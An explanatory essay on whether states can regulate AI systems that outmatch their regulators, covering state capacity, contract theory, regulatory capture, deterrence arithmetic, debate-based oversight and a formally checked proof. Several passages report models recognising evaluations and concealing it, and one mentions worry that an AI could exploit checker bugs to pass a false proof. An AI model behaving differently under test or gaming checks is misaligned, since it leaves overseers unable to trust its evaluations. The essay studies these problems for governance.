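# Can existing governments regulate AI systems more capable than their regulators?

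## What governing a more capable system requires of a state

AI regulation is the effort of governments to set and enforce rules for AI systems and the companies that build them. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on private firms. A testing body is a government body that tests models but lacks this power. Officials have long regulated firms that know their own products better than officials do. An AI system, however, may also outperform the people who check it, and it is an open question whether public agencies can still evaluate and constrain such a system.

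The question has quickly become practical. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI systems as becoming competitive with human experts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November 2026 update to the "time horizons" measure of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

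Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap may be closing, since Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had fallen clearly below it a year earlier.

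The time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, with the developers' internal data, and found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI's own work and 41 times too long for Google's.

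"Superhuman", in the sense of better than the best human experts, means little unless it refers to a specific task. An agency could be far worse than an AI system at finding flaws in code and still be about as good at deciding which tests are worth running.

### State capacity and the four tasks of regulation

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The idea owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole territory. Roman emperors had a great deal of despotic power but little infrastructural power. A modern democratic government cannot arbitrarily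 seize a rival's estate, but it can tax nearly everyone's income at source.

Mann added, however, that democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least by historical standards. A few very large AI developers look more like a dominant group than like a population of taxpayers, so a government's success with taxpayers is poor evidence of its strength against these developers.

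The political scientist Francis Fukuyama built on Mann's second kind of power in *What Is Governance?* (2013), which defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He proposes to measure governance by an agency's capacity and autonomy. Capacity covers the agency's resources and the education and professional standards of its officials, while autonomy is the room for judgment that politicians leave it. He expects governance to be worst when autonomy is very low or very high, because an agency bound by detailed orders cannot use its expertise and an agency with no orders sets its own goals.

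Fukuyama argues that capacity varies within a single state, so much that researchers in Brazil scored more than 300 federal agencies separately. A country with an excellent central bank may still have a weak AI regulator. He also rejects outcomes as a measure of state quality, because they depend on the society as well as the state. Two equally capable governments will get different results if one faces better-organised resistance. By the same reasoning, a few years without an AI disaster would be weak evidence that the regulator was good.

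To regulate, a state must be able to obtain information, judge it, make binding decisions and compel firms to comply. A well-known scheme by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin has three parts: information gathering, standard setting and behaviour modification (Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book review*, 2019). Judging is listed separately here because a regulator can hold information that it cannot assess. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of Basel II, the international rules on how much capital banks must keep, which required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators had the disclosures but lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008.

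Regulators have particular difficulty getting information about a model that its developer uses only inside the company. Their jurisdiction over such a model depends on facts such as the computing power used to train it, its capabilities and its uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator often has no authority to demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction. New York's frontier AI law partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves to a state office and renew the filing every two years. California's law does not require this registration.

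Good information and more expertise make it easier for a government to decide when to regulate, but the decision remains difficult. A government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", and Xavier (2026) discusses it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

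Fukuyama (2004) argues in *State-Building* that a state must be able to compel compliance with its laws to count as a state at all. He distinguishes a state's scope, the range of functions it takes on, from the strength of its institutions. A new AI statute widens the scope as soon as it passes, but it adds strength only if someone also supplies the staff, money and legal powers.

### Three gaps behind one phrase

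People who say that AI companies or systems are "smarter than their regulators" may mean any of three gaps, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The most familiar gap is between the regulator and the developer's staff. It is partly information asymmetry, where the firm knows facts that the regulator needs and lacks, and partly an expertise gap, where the two sides differ in what they can understand. METR encountered information asymmetry in 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's researchers saw confidential material, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. As a result, people who rely on the published version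 can't see most of the evidence behind its conclusions.

The remedies are conventional. The state needs a legal right to the documents and officials who can understand them. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and Troy Paredes urge agencies to hire computer scientists and AI researchers to work alongside their lawyers. Both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and aim as much to speed AI's adoption as to restrain it, but their argument for expertise doesn't depend on either fact. Pay is one obstacle to hiring, and a source quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise.

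A second gap separates the regulator from the AI system. Even if the firm is entirely open and the official is well trained, a test may mislead because the model recognises it as a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in the UK institute's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts this with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker guards a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if a court forced disclosure. When a model changes its behaviour under test, a regulator with full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training logs still cannot be sure what it will do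 elsewhere. The regulator needs tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use, or methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, which researchers call scalable oversight. Without either, it needs restrictions that stay safe even if the test results are wrong.

Developers also have gaps in their understanding of their own systems. In the Anthropic assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Hiring Anthropic's best people into government or issuing a subpoena would not have helped, because nobody had the answer. That leaves research, and a rule about what may happen in the meantime. Choosing that rule is a legal and political decision, which a government can make without knowing more than the developer does.

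### How regulators ordinarily work

Most regulators use the same small set of tools. Licensing rules make an activity illegal until the regulator permits it. Reporting rules require firms to send in facts at set intervals or after an accident. Inspectors look for themselves, and auditors check a firm's records or products against a standard. Penalties range from fines to recalls to loss of the licence.

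The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses several of these together on medical devices. It reviews devices before they reach the market, collects reports of adverse events afterwards, and can order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates its accountability as strong, and notes that by early 2025 the agency had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI or machine learning. Most were narrow systems, and reviewers could still assess their performance. None used generative AI, so this record provides little evidence about general-purpose models. The newer state laws on frontier developers rely mainly on reporting. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California and New York both require confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks a developer sees in its internal use of models.

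Every regulatory tool comes with a burden of proof, the rule that determines who must produce the evidence. The FDA requires a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and effective, while in many other industries a firm may sell a product until the regulator shows harm. The difference matters little when the facts are clear, but when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the first rule keeps it off the market and the second allows its sale.

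Regulators short of expertise often turn to delegated oversight, in which the regulated firm, or an auditor it pays, does the checking for them. This has advantages. The Bristol Inquiry's *Risk Regulation, Management*, which reviews self-regulation by the professions, lists insiders' expertise and the low cost of gathering information among the strengths of self-regulation, but notes that many people view it with suspicion. Basel II involved a good deal of delegation, since banks' own models measured the risk.

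Suspicion of delegation is largely about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Capture does not require bribes. *Law Proofing the Future*, summarizing the economic literature, observes that the expertise firms offer regulators is entangled with the firms' self-interest. Firms also have far more at stake in any one decision than a typical member of the public, so they have more reason to stay involved. An agency that cannot judge a claim for itself has to rely on someone who can, and the best-informed people available usually work for the developer or used to. A wide expertise gap therefore makes delegation more tempting and capture harder to notice.

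### Whether governing requires understanding

The central dispute is whether a state must understand an AI system to govern it. Some argue that an overseer who cannot independently evaluate a system cannot hold it to account. Others argue that a state can govern through means it controls, such as permits, liability and the supply of chips, without understanding how the system works.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) states the first view most explicitly. It argues that theories of legitimate government tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and courts because they can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and take the power back. The paper's main case is an AI that itself holds public authority, which is more unusual than a regulated AI product,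 but the requirement to monitor and assess applies to both.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrates the second view. It proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, and that access to advanced chips be conditional on joining the scheme. The regulator would decide whom to cover by the amount of computing power used in a training run, as a proxy for capability and risk. Measuring computing power takes much less insight than reading a model's intentions, but someone still has to know whether it tracks the danger. Xavier notes that substantial recent gains have come from methods applied after the main training run or while the model is answering, and a threshold on training alone would miss part of those gains.

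The two views may also be right about different tasks. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing tools to developers' voluntary commitments. In those ratings, public justification and people's power to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or halt a system. This fits the idea that stopping a system takes less understanding than judging it. But these are one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost presents the findings as hypotheses. The arrangements for the most capable systems were also among the most weakly designed, so the pattern could reflect poor institutions rather than the difficulty of the technology.

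Better evidence has to come from several sources, none of which answers the whole question. Economists have modelled a regulator overseeing a firm that knows more, and their results depend on what they assume about the firm. Computer scientists have proved theorems and run experiments on weak judges of strong systems, though the experiments mostly use tasks whose answers the experimenters already know. The histories of nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet show what states managed to do under pressure, but those technologies did not change their behaviour when inspected, as an AI system might. Statistical studies and accident inquiries examine outmatched regulators in other industries, where someone inside the firm usually did understand the product. Government AI testing is the closest comparison, but it has the shortest record. Interviews, documents and surveys can trace how industry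 seeks influence, though it is harder to prove from them that the influence changed a decision.

All of this evidence is limited because no state has yet regulated a system that is superhuman at most tasks. Such a system may arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means a company would rather keep its AI researchers alone than the best human team in the world without AI. The forecast relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. That estimate comes from the same assessment whose evidence neither METR nor Anthropic was sure how to interpret.

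## Economic theory of regulating a firm that knows more

Long before frontier models existed, economists studied regulators who know less than the firms they oversee, mostly with monopolies such as telephone and electricity companies in mind. Their central result is that a regulator can govern a better-informed firm by offering terms that make it in the firm's interest to reveal what it knows. This requires the regulator either to leave the firm some profit or to give up some worthwhile activity. These results are mathematical and apply to AI only as far as their assumptions hold for developers and their models.

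### Getting a firm to reveal its costs

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) is the standard treatment. In its model, a regulator announces what price and subsidy will follow from each cost report a monopolist could make, then asks the monopolist to report its costs. The regulator designs this schedule to do as well as possible for society while ensuring that the firm does not make a loss and never gains by misreporting.

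The public can lose when a firm knows its costs and the government doesn't. Suppose a government wants a project worth 7 to the public, and the firm's cost is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If the government knew the cost, it would pay exactly that amount, and the public would gain 3 or 1, an average of 2. If only the firm knows, the government can offer 6, which the firm always accepts, for a gain of 1. It can also offer 4, which the firm accepts only when its cost is 4, for a gain of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Offering 4 is therefore better for the public, but the average gain is still 0.5 lower than if the government knew the cost. The project also doesn't get built when it would cost 6, even though it is worth 7.

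Asking the firm for its cost does not help. If the government promised to pay whatever cost the firm reported, a firm with a cost of 4 would report 6 and keep the extra 2. Economists call this extra an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing something the government does not. The government can remove the incentive to lie by paying the rent to honest firms or by making a report of 6 less attractive, for instance by going ahead only some of the time after a report of 6. If it goes ahead with probability *q* after that report, a firm with a cost of 4 could earn 2*q* by lying, so the government must pay 4 + 2*q* for an honest report of 4. The government's average gain is then ½(3 − 2*q*) + ½*q*, or 1.5 − 0.5*q*. This is highest when *q* is zero, so with these numbers the government does best by making a flat offer of 4.

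Sellers face the same trade-off in auctions. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), a seller knows only that each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller earns most by setting a minimum price of 50, and so will sometimes keep an object that is worthless to the seller but valuable to a bidder.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory in 1986 to a firm that can lower its costs by working harder. The regulator sees the firm's final cost but not its effort or its initial efficiency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel Prize, describes their solution as a menu of contracts. Before production, the firm announces an expected cost, which determines a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the government will cover. The most efficient firm does best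 with a fixed price, which lets it keep everything it saves. Less efficient firms choose contracts that cover part of their overruns, so they work less hard.

Under particular assumptions about effort and costs, a menu of just two options, a fixed price or full reimbursement, achieves at least three quarters of the benefit of the ideal menu. American telephone companies under price caps have on average charged less and earned more than companies whose regulators reimbursed their costs. This is some evidence for the theory, which predicts both results, but efficient companies may have been more likely to choose caps.

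Regulators rarely have the legal power to pay or tax the firms they oversee, which limits the menu of contracts they can offer. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, solved Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and found conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. Sometimes the best policy shuts out firms with high costs. The nearest equivalent for AI is a uniform limit on what developers may release. Such a limit will block some models worth having, but it may still be the best a poorly informed regulator can do.

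Safety raises a further difficulty because customers often cannot judge it before they buy. Laffont and Tirole showed that in this situation an impatient manager who keeps every euro saved will also skimp on quality, so a regulator who cares about quality should weaken the incentive to cut costs. A developer in a competitive market keeps whatever it saves on safety testing, and much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it.

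The regulator also has to be able to keep its promises. If the government needs the same project every year, a firm that admits to a cost of 4 can expect an offer of 4 from then on, so it has a reason to hide its cost in the first year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports Laffont and Tirole's proof that, when the regulator cannot bind itself for the future, no initial contract will make every type of firm reveal itself. An AI developer likewise may test less if reporting its test results frankly leads to stricter rules for its next model. The usual remedy is to commit to infrequent reviews, which suits AI poorly because frontier models improve so quickly.

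### When a penalty deters

Regulators can also check what firms tell them. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that audits a firm after it reports high costs, and orders a refund if the actual costs were lower than the report implied. AI regulators would more often back their inspections with fines. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The chance of detection is the chance that the regulator inspects times the chance that its test finds the fault.

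A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion might gain €200 million by skipping a required safeguard. If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models, the largest possible fine is €600 million, and the regulator must detect more than one violation in three to make the violation unprofitable. If the law caps fines at $1 million, New York's limit for a first violation of its frontier AI law, no detection rate is enough, because even a developer certain of getting caught would keep nearly all of the €200 million after paying the fine.

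Even under the 3% ceiling, deterrence depends heavily on how sensitive the test is:

| Chance that the test finds the fault | Expected fine if the regulator always inspects | Inspection rate needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €540 million | above 37% |
| 50% | €300 million | above 67% |
| 40% | €240 million | above 83% |
| 20% | €120 million | no rate is enough |

If the test finds the fault less than a third of the time, more inspectors will not help, and the regulator needs a better test or a larger fine. If the test finds it only 20% of the time, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion, or 5% of turnover, even if the regulator inspected every time.

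Evaluation awareness could make a good test this weak. Suppose a test finds the fault 90% of the time when the model does not recognise it as a test, and never when the model does. If the model recognises 80% of its tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the UK institute's testing, the test finds the fault only 18% of the time overall. This is a worst case, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, but the regulator would have trouble finding out how often that happens.

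False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the regulator fines guilty developers 50% of the time and innocent ones 20% of the time, obeying the rule lowers the chance of a fine by only 30 percentage points, less than the roughly 33 needed to deter violations.

Some regulators can suspend a developer's sales as well as fine it. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €385 million a week, so a month's suspension could cost it more than the largest fine under the 3% ceiling. A regulator with this power can deter violations even if it detects fewer of them, provided the developer believes the regulator would use it.

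### How a regulator comes to serve the industry

The deterrence calculation assumes that the regulator wants to catch violations. Theories of capture drop that assumption. The classic statement is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state's power to coerce people makes it useful to firms, and Stigler listed four favours they seek from it: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

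His statistical evidence was more mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways were most vulnerable to competition from trucks, as the theory predicts. But states also set stricter limits where roads were poor, as a public-spirited regulator might have done.

Stigler's argument complicates the case for licensing frontier models, because a licence that keeps out dangerous developers can also keep out harmless competitors. When a large developer supports licensing, outsiders cannot tell from that support alone whether it is worried about safety or competition.

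Stigler's kind of capture does not require an expertise gap. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) traces capture to information the legislature lacks. In the model, an agency investigates a firm for a legislature that lacks the time and skill to do so itself. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none. A high-cost firm is happy for the legislature to see the proof. A low-cost firm would lose its information rent, so it will reward the agency for hiding the proof, usually with something subtler than a bribe, such as the prospect of a job.

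In the earlier example, the legislature has two ways to counter this. Suppose the government pays 6 whenever the agency finds nothing, so a firm with a cost of 4 gains 2 from the agency's silence. If half the value of any favour is lost before it reaches the official, for instance because of legal risk, the firm can offer a benefit worth at most 1. The government can match it by paying the official a bonus of 1 for proof of low costs. Alternatively, it can pay only 4 when the agency finds nothing. The firm then has no rent to protect, but the government loses the projects that cost 6 unless the agency can prove their cost. This is in line with Laffont and Tirole's general advice to reduce what the firm stands to gain from capture, even at some loss of efficiency.

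An AI testing body can also report that it found nothing, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is concealing a result. Pressure from people the industry harms may not prevent this. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, both the firm and the residents who suffer from its pollution can gain when the agency withholds information, and better-organised residents raise the firm's rent. A companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), gives a more hopeful account of public hearings, where watchdog groups can try to change a rule that an agency has proposed in the industry's favour.

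### Capture by sophistication

Officials can also give way to a firm without receiving anything from it. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) proposed a mechanism for this to explain why bank regulation failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Under rules based on banks' own risk models, some banks let their capital fall to as little as 2% of their total assets, unadjusted for risk.

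In the model, a bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. The regulator wants tighter rules only for bad banks. The bank can search for arguments against tighter rules, at a cost for each attempt, and choose one to show the regulator. In the paper's numerical example, half of all banks are good, and 80% of the arguments a good bank finds support its case, compared with 20% for a bad bank. Good banks therefore find a supporting argument more easily, so an argument the regulator understands is evidence that the bank is good. The regulator drops the tighter rules if this evidence raises the probability that the bank is good to at least 60%.

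Arguments also vary in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank understands arguments up to 0.7. Half of the regulators understand every argument, while the rest understand nothing above 0.5. When these weaker regulators receive an argument above 0.5, they can't tell whether it supports the bank or counts against it. The bank doesn't know which kind of regulator it has, but it can present an unfavorable argument and hope the regulator won't understand it.

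An expert would either accept the argument or refute it. A weaker regulator who rejects it without refuting it reveals that they did not understand it. In this model, an official's future salary depends on how able they appear, so the weaker regulator approves arguments they don't understand. Banks expect this and bluff, especially bad banks, which have more trouble finding a genuine argument. As banks become more sophisticated, the weaker regulator understands a smaller share of what they submit. The chance that a bank approved by this regulator is good falls from 60% towards 50%, the chance before the bank made any argument.

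The result changes if the regulator has no reputation to protect. The weaker regulator then tells the bank to bring simpler arguments and ignores more complex ones. In the model, the same banks make their case as would before an expert regulator, and the weaker regulator decides as well as the expert. The damage comes from hiding the expertise gap, and a moderate gap does no harm if the regulator can admit to it. With the example's numbers, the two regulators are equivalent only if the weaker one can follow arguments up to a complexity of about 0.27.

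Hakenes and Schnabel suggest paying regulators enough to narrow the gap, shielding them from career pressure, or using simpler rules, such as a minimum level of capital that does not depend on the bank's risk models. They do not measure how often this kind of capture happens, and their model would fit the financial crisis even if other causes mattered more.

AI could worsen the problem by making arguments easier to produce. In the basic version of the model, arguments that are easier to produce carry less information, and expert regulators respond by demanding more complex ones. A weaker regulator who has to imitate the experts would then approve even more without understanding it. AI could also help regulators check arguments, but they would need a reason to trust it.

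### Where the assumptions fail for superhuman systems

A developer has less control over a frontier model than a telephone company has over its network, and may have much less over a system that is superhuman at most tasks, including safety research. Because a fine falls on the developer rather than the model, it gives the developer a reason to try harder but changes the model's behaviour only if the developer knows how to change it. Once extra effort stops helping, a larger penalty can only persuade the developer to hold the model back. That is still useful, because the decision to train or release a model remains with people who respond to penalties.

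Contract theory also assumes that the firm knows its own costs. In a version of the example where the project is worth 7 and is equally likely to cost 4 or 12, including any harm the firm would have to compensate for, a firm that knows its cost will accept an offer of 4 only if the cost is 4. The government then gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, as much as it would with full knowledge. If the firm does not know the cost either, the expected cost is 8, which is more than the project is worth, so the government should refuse it and gain nothing. A menu of contracts can get a developer to reveal what it knows about its model, but it cannot resolve evidence that the developer's own researchers are unable to interpret, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

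Developers have investors and large revenues, so they respond to money and this assumption mostly holds. But the sums may be much larger than in the example. Under the 3% ceiling, even certain detection will not deter a developer that expects to gain more than €600 million by breaking a rule, and a company that believes it is racing for a dominant position could easily expect that much. Some of the people in charge may also have motives other than profit. Ideally, a regulator would give public-spirited decision-makers wide discretion and control selfish ones tightly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that uncertainty about motives is perhaps most troublesome when a decision's consequences appear only in the long run, as they may with AI.

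Penalties after the fact work badly when the harm is very large. A 1% chance of a disaster that costs €1 trillion has an expected cost of €10 billion. If the developer's owners can lose no more than €100 billion, the same risk costs them only €1 billion, and they will take too few precautions. If the disaster left the state unable to collect, the owners would pay nothing. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by punishing earlier conduct, such as skipping a test or concealing its result, while punishment is still possible. Requiring approval before release does not depend on later penalties, but the regulator then has to judge the model in advance.

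The assumption least likely to hold for very capable AI is that the regulator knows which facts it is missing. The government in the example does not know the project's cost, but it knows that the cost is 4 or 6 and how likely each is. Offering 4 is better only if the chance of a low cost is above one third. If the government believes the chance is one half when it is really one in five, it offers 4 and gains 0.6 on average, when offering 6 would have gained 1. Economists have used engineering models to estimate the range of possible costs for telephone networks. Nobody has a comparable model of what a system superhuman at most tasks could do, and a regulator may not know which questions to ask.

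The theories of capture apply better to AI because they concern officials and firms and depend less on the product. The remedy of letting officials admit what they do not understand also applies better. A law could place the burden of proof on the developer and protect an official who rejects a safety argument as too hard to follow. This has the same drawback as the offer of 4, because the regulator would reject some safe models. If its staff could not follow the arguments for any new model, it would have to reject them all. It could approve any of them only if a weaker judge can reliably check a stronger party's argument, a problem that computer scientists have studied directly.

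## Formal results and experiments on weaker judges checking stronger ones

Computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can verify a far stronger party's answers to a very wide range of precisely stated questions. Nobody has a comparable proof for questions in ordinary language, such as whether a model is safe to release. For those, the evidence comes from experiments in which people or weaker AI models judge stronger models. The judges have sometimes done no better than they would have by simply believing the stronger model.

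### Why checking can be easier than solving

A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Similarly, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only one multiplication to confirm that 89 and 97 do. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, meaning that the work of checking grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

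Some claims would take too long to check step by step. If someone claims that a player can force a win in a long game, listing every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe. In an interactive proof, the checker instead asks the prover a series of partly random questions, and a lying prover will almost certainly get one wrong. Adi Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It showed that a checker with little computing time can use this method to verify any claim that a computer with a modest amount of memory could settle, even if that computer would have to run for an astronomically long time. This holds even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power.

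The central technique checks an enormous sum without adding it up. Take the formula *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four possible results are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. Suppose a prover claims this total. The checker asks the prover to add the results for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and send the resulting formula in *x*. An honest prover sends 5*x* + 2. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and uses it for *x* in both the prover's formula and the original. The prover's formula gives 52. The original gives 10 when *y* is 0 and 42 when *y* is 1, which also add up to 52.

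A prover who claims that the total is 10 has to send a different formula, such as 6*x* + 2. At *x* = 10 this gives 62, and the checker catches the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula matches the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the checker might pick. The method saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has about a million trillion trillion terms and the checker needs only about 100 rounds of questions.

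Checking can therefore work despite a large difference in ability, but the checker needs the original formula and must be able to compute its value itself at least once.

### Debate before a limited judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge pick the winner. Each system would do most of the checking of its opponent's argument.

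Suppose one debater claims that a ledger with a million entries totals €5 million, and the other says this is wrong. The judge asks the first debater for separate totals for the two halves of the ledger and checks that they add up to €5 million. If the €5 million figure is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater points to that half. They then split it in the same way. After 20 rounds, the judge has done 20 additions and only has to look up the single entry that remains.

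Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing time can settle the same class of questions as in Shamir's theorem, whereas the same judge hearing only one side can settle only questions in NP. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% without a debate and 88.9% when two AI debaters chose the pixels.

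Perfect play is a strong assumption, since the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to find the winning reply. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only modest computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more.

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, with a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater in the ledger example could always locate the wrong half by adding it up, but a long technical argument may offer no such method. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes that one debater break up the claim and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its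 opponent, provided that small changes in these estimates do not change the answer. Long chains of reasoning can violate that condition. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, lowering the probability of each step from 99.99% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from about 90% to 37%.

All these results also assume that the judge gets the last small question right. With a ledger, the judge only has to read a number. In a debate about whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, even the last question might take an expert to answer, and experts might disagree.

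### A proof that nobody had read

The clearest real case of a weak checker verifying a strong solver is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, with no ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

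This was possible because the proof is formal. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, usually so that a computer can check it. Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel. The kernel needs no information about prime numbers, and it checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

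The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four requirements. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, the theorem it proves must be that statement, and every step of the proof must be valid.

Only the first requirement needed expert human judgment, and experts had largely met it in advance. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge therefore could not choose an easier version of the problem.

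Computers did most of the remaining checking. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the one in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

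The checkers themselves could have been faulty. In 2026, AI models had become good at finding bugs, and they found some in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that some people worried an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had never seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The community responded by building more checkers, which are unlikely to share the same mistake. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a proof, based on standard set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. The Lean community blog reports that people also ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, where malicious code could not interfere.

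Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. In the 265-page draft *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) tries to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical terms. The November 22 version still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians had very good reason to believe the theorem before they could follow the proof. This is relevant to the dispute about whether a state must understand an AI system to govern it, because the judge of a formal claim has to understand the claim and trust the checker, but does not have to understand the argument.

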